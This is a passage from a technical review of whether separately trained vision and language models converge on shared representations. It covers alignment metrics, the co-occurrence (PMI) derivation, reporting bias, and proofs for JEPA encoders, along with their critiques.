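Most of these experiments report only the best-matching pair of layers. Herbst and colleagues instead mapped agreement between all layers of DINOv3 and Qwen3-8B on the Wikipedia pairs. Agreement was concentrated in the later layers and highest between layer 21 of the vision model and layer 30 of the language model. The final layers never gave the best match and were sometimes far from it, perhaps because a language model's last layers are specialised for predicting the next token.

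He and colleagues found a similar rise with depth when they fitted linear maps from the layers of one model to those of the other. But early layers of the language models already predicted the later layers of the vision models, while early vision layers predicted every language layer poorly. One likely reason is that the word "dog" already names a category when it enters a language model, whereas a vision model has to derive the category from pixels over many layers.

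He and colleagues also altered the inputs to find out what the agreement depends on. In their main tests on COCO, turning the photographs grey or rotating them by 15 degrees had little effect on agreement. Removing the background and leaving only objects such as people and cars lowered it, and removing the objects instead lowered it more. This suggests that the agreement depends mainly on what a scene contains, although a vision model may also represent a picture less reliably when large parts are missing, whatever those parts showed.

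They then reduced the captions to their nouns. The language models' embeddings predicted the vision models' embeddings about as well as before, and predictions in the other direction became only moderately worse. A list of objects therefore produced much of the measured agreement, as one would expect if the models agree mostly about categories. It did not produce all of it, since shorter captions of this kind lowered agreement in both directions with the three other families of language models they tested.

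Scrambling the word order caused the largest drop in prediction scores from vision to language. This could mean that the agreement includes relations between objects, such as who is holding what. But random word order may add variation to the language embeddings that no picture could predict, which would lower the score anyway.

### Three components or a hundred

Agreement might also be confined to a small part of each representation. Researchers can test this with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. Keeping only the first few directions removes the finer variation.

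When Koepke and colleagues did this on ImageNet with DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA-3B, RSA was highest with only three components, at 0.75. Adding the rest lowered it to 0.55. They tested each of the 12 language models with individual pictures and with category averages, and RSA peaked at three components in 23 of the 24 cases. It barely declined for pairs of the same modality, falling by 0.02 for two vision models and 0.003 for two language models.

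The first three components give only a rough version of each model's own arrangement, so the later ones are not just noise. The order of distances computed from those three had a correlation of about 0.7 with the order in the complete representation, and this correlation kept rising as more components were added. Each model therefore represents finer structure that other models of its modality share, but that matches the other modality much less well.

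Herbst and colleagues, by contrast, found that agreement between DINOv2 and language models needed about 100 components, still a small fraction of the 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions in the language models' original embeddings. With very few components, the neighbour score collapsed. On the Wikipedia pairs, keeping enough components for 40% of the variance preserved the score or improved it slightly for most models. The detailed captions of DOCCI required a larger share of the variance.

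The two numbers are compatible because they come from different measures. RSA mostly compares distances between unrelated pictures, and three broad directions can put many of those distances in the same order in both models. But these directions can't identify a picture's ten closest matches, because too many different pictures have nearly the same three coordinates. Finding the matches also requires finer components, which agree only partly between the models but still narrow down the candidates.

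Adding a component on which the models agree weakly can therefore lower RSA while raising the neighbour score. Two film critics, for example, might agree closely on genre and only loosely on quality. Comparing films on quality as well as genre lowers the critics' average agreement but makes them more likely to name some of the same films as most similar to a given one. So the peak at three components does not show that vision and language models share only three distinctions. The studies also used different images and captions, which may explain some of the difference between their results.

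### How high the scores can go

Separately trained models get much higher neighbour scores on collections with better captions than Wikipedia's than the 0.16 of the 2024 experiment. Herbst and colleagues compared these models with three trained on images and text together: CLIP, the similar SigLIP 2, and Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, a more recent model for searching images and text. All scores are for ten neighbours among 1,024 items.

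| Models | WIT-1024 | COCO | DOCCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately trained vision and language models | 0.143 | above 0.3 | above 0.3 |
| CLIP | 0.199 | 0.317 | 0.292 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.079 | 0.285 | 0.258 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B | 0.218 | 0.407 | 0.445 |

The WIT-1024 figure in the first row is for DINOv3 and Qwen3-8B. The other two are for DINOv2 or DINOv3 paired with language models that were trained further to give similar embeddings to texts with similar meanings. These pairs surpassed CLIP on COCO and DOCCI, which is surprising because CLIP's image and text encoders were trained together.

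There are three reasons to be cautious about this. CLIP's training does not directly require an image's neighbours among images to match its caption's neighbours among captions. CLIP's text encoder also accepts only 77 tokens, so Herbst and colleagues had to split the long DOCCI captions into pieces and average the results. Finally, on WIT-1024, CLIP was well ahead of DINOv3 and Qwen3-8B.

The comparison with Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B may be more informative. It scored 0.445 on DOCCI with the same kind of pictures and captions, so missing information cannot explain why separately trained models stay near 0.3. This supports Koepke and colleagues' view that part of the gap is a difference in organisation. The evidence is not conclusive, because joint training could also raise the score by making the image embeddings leave out visual details that captions rarely mention.

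Pairs of models of the same modality scored about 0.5 in these tests, and the best pair of layers from two vision models scored 0.538 on the Wikipedia images. By this measure, separately trained vision and language models agree more than half as much as same-modality models do on well-captioned photographs. However, the gallery had only 1,024 items, so the scores reflect agreement about fairly broad neighbourhoods. Experiments with larger galleries suggest that the ratio would be much lower at a finer scale.

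### Several captions for one picture

All of these scores assume a one-to-one match between pictures and captions. Koepke and colleagues relaxed this assumption using CycleReward, a dataset with 11 generated captions for each real image and 12 generated images for each text prompt. The neighbour score with k = 10 fell from 0.110 to 0.008 as they added captions, and from 0.119 to 0.012 as they added images. It also fell on real Wikipedia data with up to five captions per image or five images per caption.

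The measure itself produces much of this fall, so the fall is weaker evidence against convergence than it looks. If a photograph of a harbour has 11 captions, the ten nearest neighbours of one caption in the language model may be the other ten. In the vision model, the photograph cannot be its own neighbour, so its ten nearest must be other pictures. The two lists then have nothing in common, even if both models arrange harbours, beaches and streets in exactly the same way.

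Koepke and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation of the neighbour score. On the same data, CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 as they added images and between 0.47 and 0.50 as they added captions, and RSA was similarly steady, so the extra images and captions barely changed the agreement on the overall arrangement. This is a reason to distrust neighbour scores on data with several captions per image or several images per caption, which is common outside curated test sets. In the English Wikipedia collection, for example, 24.6% of images have more than one caption and 7.1% of captions belong to more than one image.

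He, Trott and Khosla (2025), in *Many-to-Many, Yet Convergent*, reported what seems to be the opposite result: several captions or images per item increase agreement. As in their longer study, they averaged the captions into one point, so the captions did not compete for places among the nearest neighbours. Averaging several generated images for one caption also raised agreement. In the longer study, this benefit levelled off at about seven images and was larger for predictions from language to vision. The two groups' findings are compatible because the other group treated the extra captions as separate items.

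Extra material seems to help with video too. *Dynamic Reflections* (2025) found that agreement between video and text generally rose with the number of frames and depended strongly on the number of captions available at test time. A simple formula based on these two numbers accounted for 98% of the variation in one vision model's scores and more than 99% in another's.

He and colleagues interpret the benefit of averaging as evidence of a common core of meaning that becomes clearer when the noise in individual captions cancels out. They may well be right, but that core consists of what the captions share. If one caption of the harbour mentions the red hull of a boat and another the clouds, averaging weakens both details and strengthens "harbour". The linear maps they used are also a more lenient test than comparing neighbours, because the maps can stretch the directions on which the models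 agree and shrink the others. The rise in agreement is therefore compatible with the results from large galleries, where the models disagree about which of many similar harbours is the closest match.

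## The argument that pictures and text share one set of statistics

Besides the trend in their data, Huh and colleagues offer theoretical reasons to expect convergence. They argue that training pushes capable networks toward the same solution, and they calculate what a model of pictures and a model of text would have in common in an idealised world. The hypothesis depends heavily on this calculation, because training could push all vision models toward one solution and all language models toward a different one.

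### Three pressures on a network

Each added task or training example rules out some representations, so networks trained on enough of both should end up with similar ones. Huh and colleagues call this the multitask scaling hypothesis, and they count next-token prediction as a large collection of tasks. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) proved a related result for two networks that solve the same hard task without redundant units. A task is hard in their sense if it forces a layer to use many of its nonlinear units. If the two networks' final layers agree up to a linear map, their earlier layers almost always agree too, even unit by unit in simple networks.

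How far this extends to pictures and text is doubtful. DINOv2 and a language model solve different tasks, and the set of good solutions to each task can shrink without the two sets becoming more alike. Yamins and Nayebi draw the same distinction and consider the support for the Platonic hypothesis mostly empirical so far.

The capacity hypothesis holds that larger networks are more likely to converge because they can represent more functions. If a best representation exists, two small networks may miss it in different ways, while two large ones both come close. This assumes that the best representation is nearly the same for training on pictures and training on text, which is the point in dispute. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that a representation depends on the items fed into a model as well as the model itself, so capacity alone is unlikely to explain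 the agreement.

The simplicity bias hypothesis addresses a gap in the other two, which do not rule out networks computing the same outputs through very different internal representations. Huh and colleagues expect networks to tend toward simple solutions, and larger networks to do so more strongly. They attribute this partly to the training process itself and partly to explicit penalties such as weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small.

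Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, give a reason to doubt that simplicity is the cause. They studied linear networks, in which one layer can stretch a representation and the next can undo the stretching, so infinitely many internal representations produce the same output. Almost none of these match between two networks. Yet ordinary training on small random batches leads to solutions in which every layer of one network matches every layer of the other, up to rotation and scale. Ziyin and Chuang attribute this to a side effect of such training, which favours solutions with small gradients. All the solutions compute the same function, so neither capacity nor the simplicity of the function can explain why training reaches the matching ones. When weight decay determines the solution instead, the perfect match disappears.

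Their proof covers only linear networks that predict the same labels from inputs carrying the same information. If one network's labels are transformed, the match fails again. This restriction is serious here because vision and language models are trained to predict different things.

Ramidi and Scharp (2026) point out in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* that the three pressures explain why agreement might grow, but not why pictures and text should share any structure. Huh and colleagues use co-occurrence to explain that shared structure.

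### From co-occurrence to a shared kernel

The idea is that things found together in the world tend to appear together in both pictures and writing. Roads and Love (2019) had already made this argument in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, using the example of grass, rabbits, mice, foxes and owls. Huh and colleagues turned it into the derivation below.

1. The world is a sequence of discrete events, drawn from an unknown probability distribution.
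2. An observation function turns each event z into a picture x, and another turns it into a text y. Both are deterministic and one-to-one, so that different events never give the same picture or the same text.
3. Two observations form a positive pair if they occur close together in time. P(x₁, x₂) is the probability that a positive pair consists of x₁ and x₂, and P(x₁) is the overall probability of x₁.
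4. A contrastive learner receives a mixture of positive pairs and random pairs, and learns to tell them apart using the inner product of the two embeddings. If a share q of the training pairs is positive, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a particular pair is positive:

   q P(x₁, x₂) / ( (1 − q) P(x₁) P(x₂) )

5. The learner does best if the inner product equals the logarithm of these odds:

   ⟨f(x₁), f(x₂)⟩ = log[ P(x₁, x₂) / (P(x₁) P(x₂)) ] + log[ q / (1 − q) ]

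6. The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two observations. It is positive if they occur together more often than they would by coincidence, and negative if they do so less often. The second term is the same for every pair, so the model's kernel equals PMI plus a constant.
7. Because the observation functions are one-to-one, a pair of pictures has the same probability as the pair of events behind it, and so does the corresponding pair of texts. PMI is therefore the same for pictures, texts and events, and the two models have the same kernel up to a constant.

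Centring a kernel removes any constant added to it, so CKA between the two models would be exactly 1.

The fifth step assumes that embeddings with the required inner products exist. Some tables of numbers cannot be the inner products of any set of embeddings. Huh and colleagues prove that the required embeddings exist, with a suitable constant, if each event is likely enough to recur within a short time.

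### A world of four events

Suppose the world consists of four equally likely events: seeing a spaniel (a), a terrier (b), a lorry (c) or a bus (d). Each has probability 0.25, so any pair would have probability 0.0625 if the two events were independent. The joint probabilities below are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| Pair | Joint probability | PMI |
|---|---|---|
| Any event with itself | 0.13 | log(0.13/0.0625) = 0.73 |
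| Spaniel and terrier, or lorry and bus | 0.07 | log(0.07/0.0625) = 0.11 |
| Either dog and either vehicle | 0.025 | log(0.025/0.0625) = −0.92 |

No embeddings have exactly these inner products, but if we add about 0.25 to every entry, three coordinates are enough:

- spaniel: (0.82, 0.56, 0)
- terrier: (0.82, −0.56, 0)
- lorry: (−0.82, 0, 0.56)
- bus: (−0.82, 0, −0.56)

The first coordinate separates dogs from vehicles, the second separates the two dogs, and the third separates the two vehicles. These categories follow from which sightings tend to occur together, and the learner was given no labels for them.

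Now suppose that captions use the single word "dog" for both the spaniel and the terrier. The probability of "dog" is 0.5. The probability that both captions in a pair are "dog" is 0.13 + 0.13 + 0.07 + 0.07 = 0.40, so

PMI("dog", "dog") = log(0.40/0.25) = 0.47

The text model has one value, 0.47, where the image model has two, 0.73 and 0.11. The PMI of "dog" with either vehicle is still −0.92. The text model therefore still separates dogs from vehicles, but not the two dogs from each other.

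This loss barely affects some measures. CKA between the image kernel and the caption kernel is 0.98. With one picture of each event, the spaniel's nearest neighbour is the terrier in both models, and the mutual nearest-neighbour score with k = 1 is perfect. If the test set has five pictures of each event, the four nearest neighbours of a spaniel picture are the other spaniels, but its caption is identical to nine others. If the text model breaks ties at random, its four nearest neighbours will include only 1.8 of the other spaniels on average. The score with k = 4 is then 0.44 for the dogs and 1 for the vehicles, or 0.72 overall. Agreement on real images and captions also falls in larger galleries, and missing detail of this kind is one possible reason.

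### Whether one observation fits one event

Real pictures and texts do not correspond one to one. A text may not fully convey what it is like to see a solar eclipse, and a picture may not convey a belief in freedom of speech. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation does not strictly hold if observations lose information or vary at random.

The one-to-one requirement is somewhat stronger than necessary. Suppose half of all writers call the spaniel a "spaniel" and the other half call it a "cocker", whatever they are writing about. Each word's probability and its joint probability with any other word then fall by half, so PMI does not change. Captions can vary without harm if each still identifies its event. The problem is captions that fit several events, such as the thousands of Wikipedia captions that read "Town hall".

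### Whether the models learn in this way

The derivation applies to contrastive learners, so it fits CLIP better than it fits the models that matter most for the hypothesis. Next-token prediction constrains the inner product between a context and a token, but not between two captions. Experiments on the hypothesis also average over a caption's tokens and usually find the best match before the final layer. The derivation covers neither token averages nor earlier layers.

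Huh and colleagues respond that other theoretical and empirical work has also found co-occurrence relations in predictive models. This is plausible, but it does not give an exact kernel.

A harder problem is that the derivation uses the same kind of positive pairs for both modalities, events close together in time, whereas DINOv2's pairs come from the same photograph and a language model's come from the same document. Things that appear together in a photograph may not appear together in a page of text, so even two ideal learners could arrive at different PMI values. Balestriero and LeCun's theorem avoids this problem by assuming different training pairs.

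### Whether pictures and text sample the same events

People tend not to write down what everybody knows, a habit linguists call reporting bias. *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of bananas. People agree that bananas are typically yellow, but "green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books.

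Paik and colleagues asked people how often each of 521 common objects has each of 11 colours, and compared the answers with word counts from books. A colour word preceded 5.6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, and 20% of mentions of objects that come in any colour, such as shirts. Predictions from the language models they tested, including GPT-2 and RoBERTa, were closer to the skewed colour frequencies in the text than to people's answers.

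Reporting bias can change PMI even if every event has its own word. In the four-event world, suppose writers leave out half of all spaniels at random. The spaniel's PMI rises from 0.73 to 1.09 with itself, from 0.11 to 0.32 with the terrier, and from −0.92 to −0.81 with the vehicles. The spaniel's neighbours keep their order, but the two kernels no longer match. Gröger and colleagues reported a broadly similar pattern in real models, which still agreed on neighbours after their correction but no longer agreed on distances.

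Larger language models seem to overcome some of this bias. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, found that models such as PaLM and GPT-3 were much better than smaller ones at naming an object's typical colour, and closer to human judgement. This supports the growth claim but doesn't fit the derivation well, because a learner that matched the co-occurrence of adjacent words would reproduce the bias more faithfully as it improved. Larger models presumably draw on wider context, such as a passage that describes something as "yellow as a banana".

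There is also direct evidence that co-occurrence in pictures resembles co-occurrence in text. Roads and Love applied the same embedding method to a large body of web text and to the labels of about nine million images, counting two labels as co-occurring if they applied to the same image. They then paired the words with the image labels in many ways, from mostly right to mostly wrong, and computed RSA for each pairing. Pairings with more correct matches tended to have higher RSA scores, with a rank correlation of 0.98 for 300 concepts but only 0.16 for ten. With a large set of concepts, the text and image embeddings therefore share enough structure to favour the correct pairing.

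Again, the broad structure mattered most. Swapping two concepts from one group, such as two fruits, lowered the score by 0.16% on average, and swapping concepts from different groups, such as a fruit and a musical instrument, lowered it by 1.31%. The main weakness of this evidence is that the image labels are words, so the images were already grouped according to human vocabulary. Roads and Love also obtained relatively high agreement from pixels, using a network trained without labels.

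### The colour study

Huh and colleagues tested their argument on colours. For images, they took 300,000 random pixel colours from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and estimated how often two colours occur within four pixels of each other. They computed PMI from these frequencies and arranged the colours in three dimensions so that colours with high PMI were close together.

For text, they put 20 colour words into three short sentences each, such as one saying that "this color" is red, and averaged the sentence embeddings. They did this with SimCSE, which learns contrastively, and RoBERTa, which learns by predicting missing words. They arranged each model's colours in three dimensions too, then rotated and rescaled all the layouts to fit CIELAB, a colour space in which equal distances are meant to look like equal differences to people.

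All three layouts roughly matched the human one. The result for RoBERTa is the most useful, because it suggests that the argument extends beyond contrastive learners. This study builds on an earlier one by Abdou and colleagues, which also found that the match with human perception improves as language models grow.

The study is small, and it presents the match as plots without a score. It also tests the derivation less directly than it seems to, because the derivation requires the same pairs of events in both modalities, and here the pairs differ. Similar colours are close together in almost any photograph because adjacent pixels often belong to one surface whose shade changes gradually. Colour words occur together for other reasons, such as people comparing shades or listing the colours a shirt comes in. The layouts match anyway, which suggests that the result may not depend on identical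 pairs, at least for something as simple as colour. But text can reflect how colours relate to one another and still misrepresent which objects have them, as the example of bananas shows.

### A cap set by shared information

For observations that lose information, Huh and colleagues suggest a weaker claim, that two models will agree only up to a limit set by the information their inputs share and by each model's capacity. Their result for longer captions fits this idea.

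Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, tested under more controlled conditions whether shared information caps alignment. They constructed two artificial modalities with some features in common and some unique to each, and trained separate encoders on them to predict the same label. They varied the share of unique features but kept the total number of features that determined the label constant. As unique features replaced shared ones, the highest CKA reached by any pair of encoders fell. Deeper encoders agreed considerably more when few features were unique, but depth made much less difference when many were. These results support the cap and limit the capacity hypothesis, since larger models cannot agree about information that only one of them receives.

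Tjandrasuwita and colleagues saw a similar decline in alignment between DINOv2 and language models when they deleted characters from Wikipedia captions and replaced pixels with noise. That experiment is harder to interpret because the damaged inputs are unlike the models' training data. The models may represent them badly for reasons unrelated to shared information.

The cap is difficult to refute in its present form. No formula converts shared information into a maximum score, so a defender can attribute any shortfall to missing information or to models that are too small. Such a formula would be hard to find because a given amount of shared information does not correspond to any particular level of agreement. In the four-event world, each picture carries 2 bits and each caption carries 1.5 bits, all of which it shares with the picture. Yet CKA is 0.98, and the neighbour score is either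 1 or 0.72, depending on how many pictures of each event the test includes.

A fair test would keep the pictures and captions the same and change only the models. If some pair of models agrees much more than others on identical inputs, missing information cannot explain the others' lower agreement. Existing results do not settle the question. Koepke and colleagues doubt that missing information explains the gap, because longer captions eventually stopped narrowing it. But Herbst and colleagues found that separately trained vision and language models can agree as closely as some models trained explicitly to align pictures with text. Joint training therefore does not always produce the higher agreement that would be evidence against a limit set by missing information.

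Where a jointly trained model agrees more, a defender of the hypothesis can reply that the separately trained models lack capacity. To rule that out, researchers would have to track several generations of vision and language models on one set of detailed captions. The reply would fail if the separately trained models became much more capable but the gap to the best jointly trained models stayed the same.

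### What the endpoint would be a model of

If the derivation held exactly, both models would contain a table of how much more often things occur together than they would by chance. *Reality and Practice*, a 2026 paper, accepts the evidence of convergence and the use of kernels, but argues that the claim about reality does not follow. The mathematics compares representations only through relations between items and ends in a statistic of the distribution that generates the data, so the argument does not need Plato's ideal reality.

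*Reality and Practice* offers another interpretation, based on Wittgenstein's later philosophy. On this view, categories are useful ways of compressing experience, and their members resemble one another in overlapping ways but share no essence. Pictures and words correspond because people use them together, within limits imposed by the physical world. Models therefore converge on the way people use them at a particular time, which may change as people's practices change.

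Ramidi and Scharp reach a similar conclusion by separating five claims that they think the 2024 paper conflates: that representations from different modalities share a structure, that this structure is growing, that it represents the world accurately, that it does so with increasing accuracy, and that it represents the fundamental structure of reality. They defend only the first claim, reject the last, and take no position on the other three.

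One of their reasons is that the shared structure includes things that do not exist. The word for "dragon" is close to those for "serpent" and "monster" in both English and Portuguese, and pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents and monsters, but there are no dragons to represent. Other words describe how the world affects us. Lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has been in warm water and hot to a hand that has been in cold water, so "hot" and "cold" may not name anything fundamental.

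Huh and colleagues could reply, from their own footnotes, that an event in their derivation need not be a physical state of the world and can be any variable that indexes observations. They note, citing Nettleship's 1897 commentary, that some scholars read the cave allegory as rejecting a true state of the world. On that reading, the joint distribution of the indices is itself the platonic reality. Adopting it concedes the main point of *Reality and Practice* in advance, because "reality" then means only that distribution.

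Ramidi and Scharp say that the 2024 framework cannot model cases like dragons. That seems too strong if, as in the footnote, an event can be any index. Dragons appear with castles and knights in both paintings and stories, which is enough to give them a PMI with each.

However, the reply makes the claim much weaker. If reality is whatever distribution the data come from, any model that fits its data well is a model of reality by definition. The substantive question is then whether pictures and text come from the same distribution, and the evidence on reporting bias suggests they only partly do. The main text of the 2024 paper also seems to make a stronger claim than the footnote. It relates the hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that science is converging on the truth, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that this comparison makes the stronger reading hard to avoid.

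The results of Liu and colleagues give the stronger reading some support, since the larger models came closer to the colours objects have than simple word counts would. But the study measured the models against human judgement, which is also part of human practice. A better test would use a vision model trained on images that nobody chose to take, such as those from automatic cameras. If its representations matched those of language models as closely as DINOv2's do, people's choices of what to photograph could not explain the match.

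## A proof for encoders trained on matched observations

The co-occurrence argument assumes that pictures and text have the same positive pairs, which is not true of DINOv2 and language models. In October 2026, Balestriero and LeCun used this assumption to prove that, under certain conditions, encoders trained separately on different modalities learn exactly the same arrangement. Their experiments test whether encoders agree more when training is closer to those conditions.

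The theorem concerns joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), a family of training methods that LeCun proposed in 2022. A JEPA learns to give the two members of a positive pair similar embeddings. An encoder could do this perfectly by giving every input the same embedding, so training also needs something to prevent this collapse. In the version that is easiest to analyse, it is a constraint called whitening. Across the whole dataset, each coordinate of the embedding must have mean 0 and variance 1, and no two coordinates may be correlated. The encoder f then minimises

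average of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² over positive pairs (x, x′)

Many JEPAs have an additional network that predicts one embedding from the other. The theorem covers only those that compare the two embeddings directly.

### Why the proof is short

The theorem has four assumptions:

1. The world has a finite number of possible states.
2. Each modality renders every state without loss (one to one, as in the co-occurrence argument).
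3. The positive pairs are the same in terms of the world. If 14% of the picture pairs join a spaniel and a terrier, so do 14% of the text pairs.
4. The training problem has only one best solution, apart from rotations of it.

The proof also assumes that training finds the best solution and that data are unlimited. Under these conditions, a single rotation maps every picture's embedding onto that of its text, so the mutual nearest-neighbour score and CKA would both be 1.

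The proof takes only a few lines because a lossless rendering just relabels the states. The training loss depends on which embedding each state gets and how often two states form a pair, regardless of whether the input was pixels or words. The image encoder and the text encoder are therefore trained on the same optimization problem. If that problem has one solution up to rotation, both encoders must arrive at it. The same reasoning applies to sound, video or any number of modalities.

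### When there is only one solution

Whether the fourth assumption holds depends on the positive pairs. In the four-event world of the previous section, we can check it by dividing each joint probability by the square root of the product of the two events' own probabilities, which is always 0.25 here. This gives the normalised matrix:

| | Spaniel | Terrier | Lorry | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaniel | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
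| Terrier | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Lorry | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Bus | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.52 |

An eigenvector of this matrix assigns a number to each event, and multiplying it by the matrix only rescales those numbers. The scaling factor, called the eigenvalue, is here also the correlation between the numbers assigned to the two members of a positive pair.

| Eigenvalue | What the eigenvector separates |
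|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, since all events get the same number |
| 0.6 | Dogs from vehicles |
| 0.24 | The spaniel from the terrier |
| 0.24 | The lorry from the bus |

Whitening rules out the first eigenvector, because its coordinate would not vary. A JEPA with k dimensions does best by using the k eigenvectors with the next highest eigenvalues. With one dimension, it must separate dogs from vehicles, and only the choice of which group gets the positive sign is arbitrary.

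With two dimensions, the solution is no longer unique, because two eigenvectors tie for second place. An image encoder might use its second dimension to separate the two dogs, while a text encoder might use its own to separate the two vehicles. Both would have the lowest possible loss. After the best rotation, the average squared distance between their embeddings would be 2, half the value for two unrelated embeddings. Balestriero and LeCun therefore require a gap between the kth eigenvalue and the next one.

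With three dimensions, the solution is unique again because the encoder has to use all the remaining eigenvectors. But whitening gives them equal variance, which places the four events at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, so the spaniel is as far from the terrier as from the bus. The two encoders learn the same arrangement, but it no longer reflects which events occur together.

Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, raises a problem with the phrase "two observations of one scene", which Balestriero and LeCun use for suitable pairs. If both members of every pair show exactly the same state, the normalised matrix has 1 on the diagonal and 0 everywhere else, so all its eigenvalues are 1 and there is no gap. In the four-event world, an image encoder that separated dogs from vehicles and a text encoder that separated the spaniel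 and lorry from the terrier and bus would both have zero loss.

This refutes the simpler claim that two descriptions of the same scene are always enough. The pairs also have to carry information about which scenes are related. The theorem is unaffected because its formal statement allows pairs that join different but related states, as the table above does.

Real captions may supply some of that information, since "a dog runs on the beach" fits many photographs. This could partly explain why Balestriero and LeCun got better results with random fragments of captions, which raised the share of Flickr photographs matched with the correct caption from 18.5% to 24.6%. They attribute the gain to fragments keeping only what two descriptions have in common, but a fragment also fits more scenes and so connects them. However, the theorem doesn't apply when a caption fits several scenes, because that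 violates the second assumption.

The proof of uniqueness also covers only whitening. Balestriero and LeCun ran their experiments with LeJEPA, their own method, which prevents collapse with a penalty that pushes the distribution of the embeddings toward a Gaussian (a bell curve). They assume uniqueness under this penalty without proving it, and Xu (2026), in *Good Views Are Not Enough*, constructed a world in which uniqueness fails.

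Xu's world has two scenes with two observations each. An encoder whose output depends only on the scene produces two values, which fit a bell curve poorly. Four values, such as 0.1 and 1.3 for one scene and −0.1 and −1.3 for the other, fit better. The improvement outweighs the penalty for separating observations of the same scene, so every optimal encoder separates them in at least one scene. Swapping the values of two such observations gives another encoder that is equally good but is not a rotation of the first.

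In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero prove the more favourable result that LeJEPA recovers a world's underlying variables, up to a linear map, if those variables have a Gaussian distribution. No other distribution guarantees this within the class of worlds they study. The Gaussian penalty therefore suits some worlds better than others, and Xu's small example does not show how often it fails on real data.

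### When the pairs differ

If the two modalities have different positive pairs, a second theorem limits how far apart their embeddings can be:

distance ≤ (2√2 / δ) × min( √k ‖K₁ − K₂‖₂ , ‖K₁ − K₂‖_F )

The distance is the root-mean-square distance between the two embeddings of a state after the best rotation. K₁ and K₂ are the normalised matrices of the two modalities. The first norm is the largest absolute eigenvalue of their difference, and the second is the square root of the sum of the difference's squared entries. δ is the gap between the kth eigenvalue of K₂ and the next. The bound is weak when δ is small, because a slight change in the pairs can then alter which eigenvectors are among the first k.

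For example, suppose the spaniel and the lorry are brown and the terrier and the bus are white. Picture pairs follow the table above, but a share w of the text pairs follows a similar table that groups events by colour. For text, the eigenvalue is then 0.6 − 0.36w for separating dogs from vehicles and 0.24 + 0.36w for separating brown from white.

With w = 0.1, the bound guarantees that the distance between one-dimensional embeddings is at most 0.35, compared with 1.41 for unrelated embeddings. The actual distance is 0, because the text encoder still separates dogs from vehicles, as it does until w reaches 0.5. Above 0.5, it separates brown from white instead, and its agreement with the image encoder disappears at once. The change would be more gradual with larger embeddings and less tidy worlds, but the example shows that encoders trained on fairly different pairs can agree perfectly, and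 that a small further change in the pairs can destroy that agreement.

The bound is loose in general. In 300 random worlds that Balestriero and LeCun simulated, the actual distance never exceeded 18% of the bound.

### Two observations or two versions of one

So far, each state in the model has one picture and one text. To allow for several, Balestriero and LeCun add a nuisance, which is whatever varies between observations of the same state, such as a caption's wording or a photograph's viewpoint. They distinguish two kinds of positive pair. "Good views" are separate observations, such as two people's captions of one scene. "Bad views" are altered versions of a single observation, such as two crops of a photograph or two copies of a caption with different words masked.

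Two masked copies of a caption share its wording as well as its subject, so wording helps the encoder match them. Suppose the copies have a correlation of 0.6 along the direction that separates dogs from vehicles, 0.5 along one that separates formal from chatty wording, and 0.24 along the directions that separate the two dogs or the two vehicles. A two-dimensional encoder will represent the two directions with the highest correlations, so one of its dimensions will represent wording. A photograph contains no wording, so this dimension cannot match anything in an image encoder. The average squared distance between the two encoders' representations, after the best rotation, is then at least 2 out of 4. If different people write the two captions, their wording is unrelated, and representing it does not help the encoder match them.

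Each dimension that an encoder uses for nuisance adds at least 2 to this squared distance. This result does not require a gap between eigenvalues, and Li accepts that it holds despite the objection about identical states. But it gives only a minimum, so two encoders that represent no nuisance can still differ.

Balestriero and LeCun estimated how much of a text encoder's embedding the scene explains, using Flickr photographs with five captions each. With 32 dimensions, the scene explained a share of 0.80 when the encoder was trained on matched captions, 0.66 when it was trained on masked copies and 0.61 when it was trained on next-token prediction. The encoders' agreement with DINOv2 followed the same order. For matched captions, the squared distance from DINOv2 was still 33.5 out of 64, far above the minimum of 12.6 that wording accounts for, so other causes must explain most of the disagreement.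 One may be that DINOv2 learned from crops and so probably represents viewpoint and lighting.

### Next-token prediction as training on parts of one document

For a language model with context embedding h(c) and a vector w_v for each possible token v, the loss when the next token is y is

−⟨h(c), w_y⟩ + log Σᵥ exp⟨h(c), w_v⟩

The first term pulls the context's embedding toward the next token's vector. The second keeps the model from giving every token a high score, so it serves as the term that prevents collapse. Next-token prediction thus has the form of a JEPA whose positive pairs come from within one document. The beginning of a document and its continuation share an author and a style, so a model that represents style predicts better. Balestriero and LeCun expect this to reduce language models' agreement with vision models.

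The algebra is exact, but they call this last step heuristic. Their result about nuisance assumes one encoder for both members of a pair, whereas a language model embeds contexts and tokens differently. The language model's best solution is also unique only up to an invertible linear map, which can change distances and neighbours.

They also suggest why scale helps language models. Contexts followed by the same token get similar embeddings, and so act as indirect positive pairs. But one shared token gives little information about a scene, and common words such as "the" connect unrelated scenes. A model would therefore need very many overlapping contexts for these links to group descriptions of the same scene.

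In *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give a more positive account of next-token prediction. They generated artificial languages from grammars with the same upper-level rules but different lower-level ones. To predict the next token as well as possible, a model has to infer the hidden upper levels, so its middle layers represent the languages similarly. Transformers trained on these languages behaved much as the theory predicts, and the similarity grew with model quality and the amount of data.

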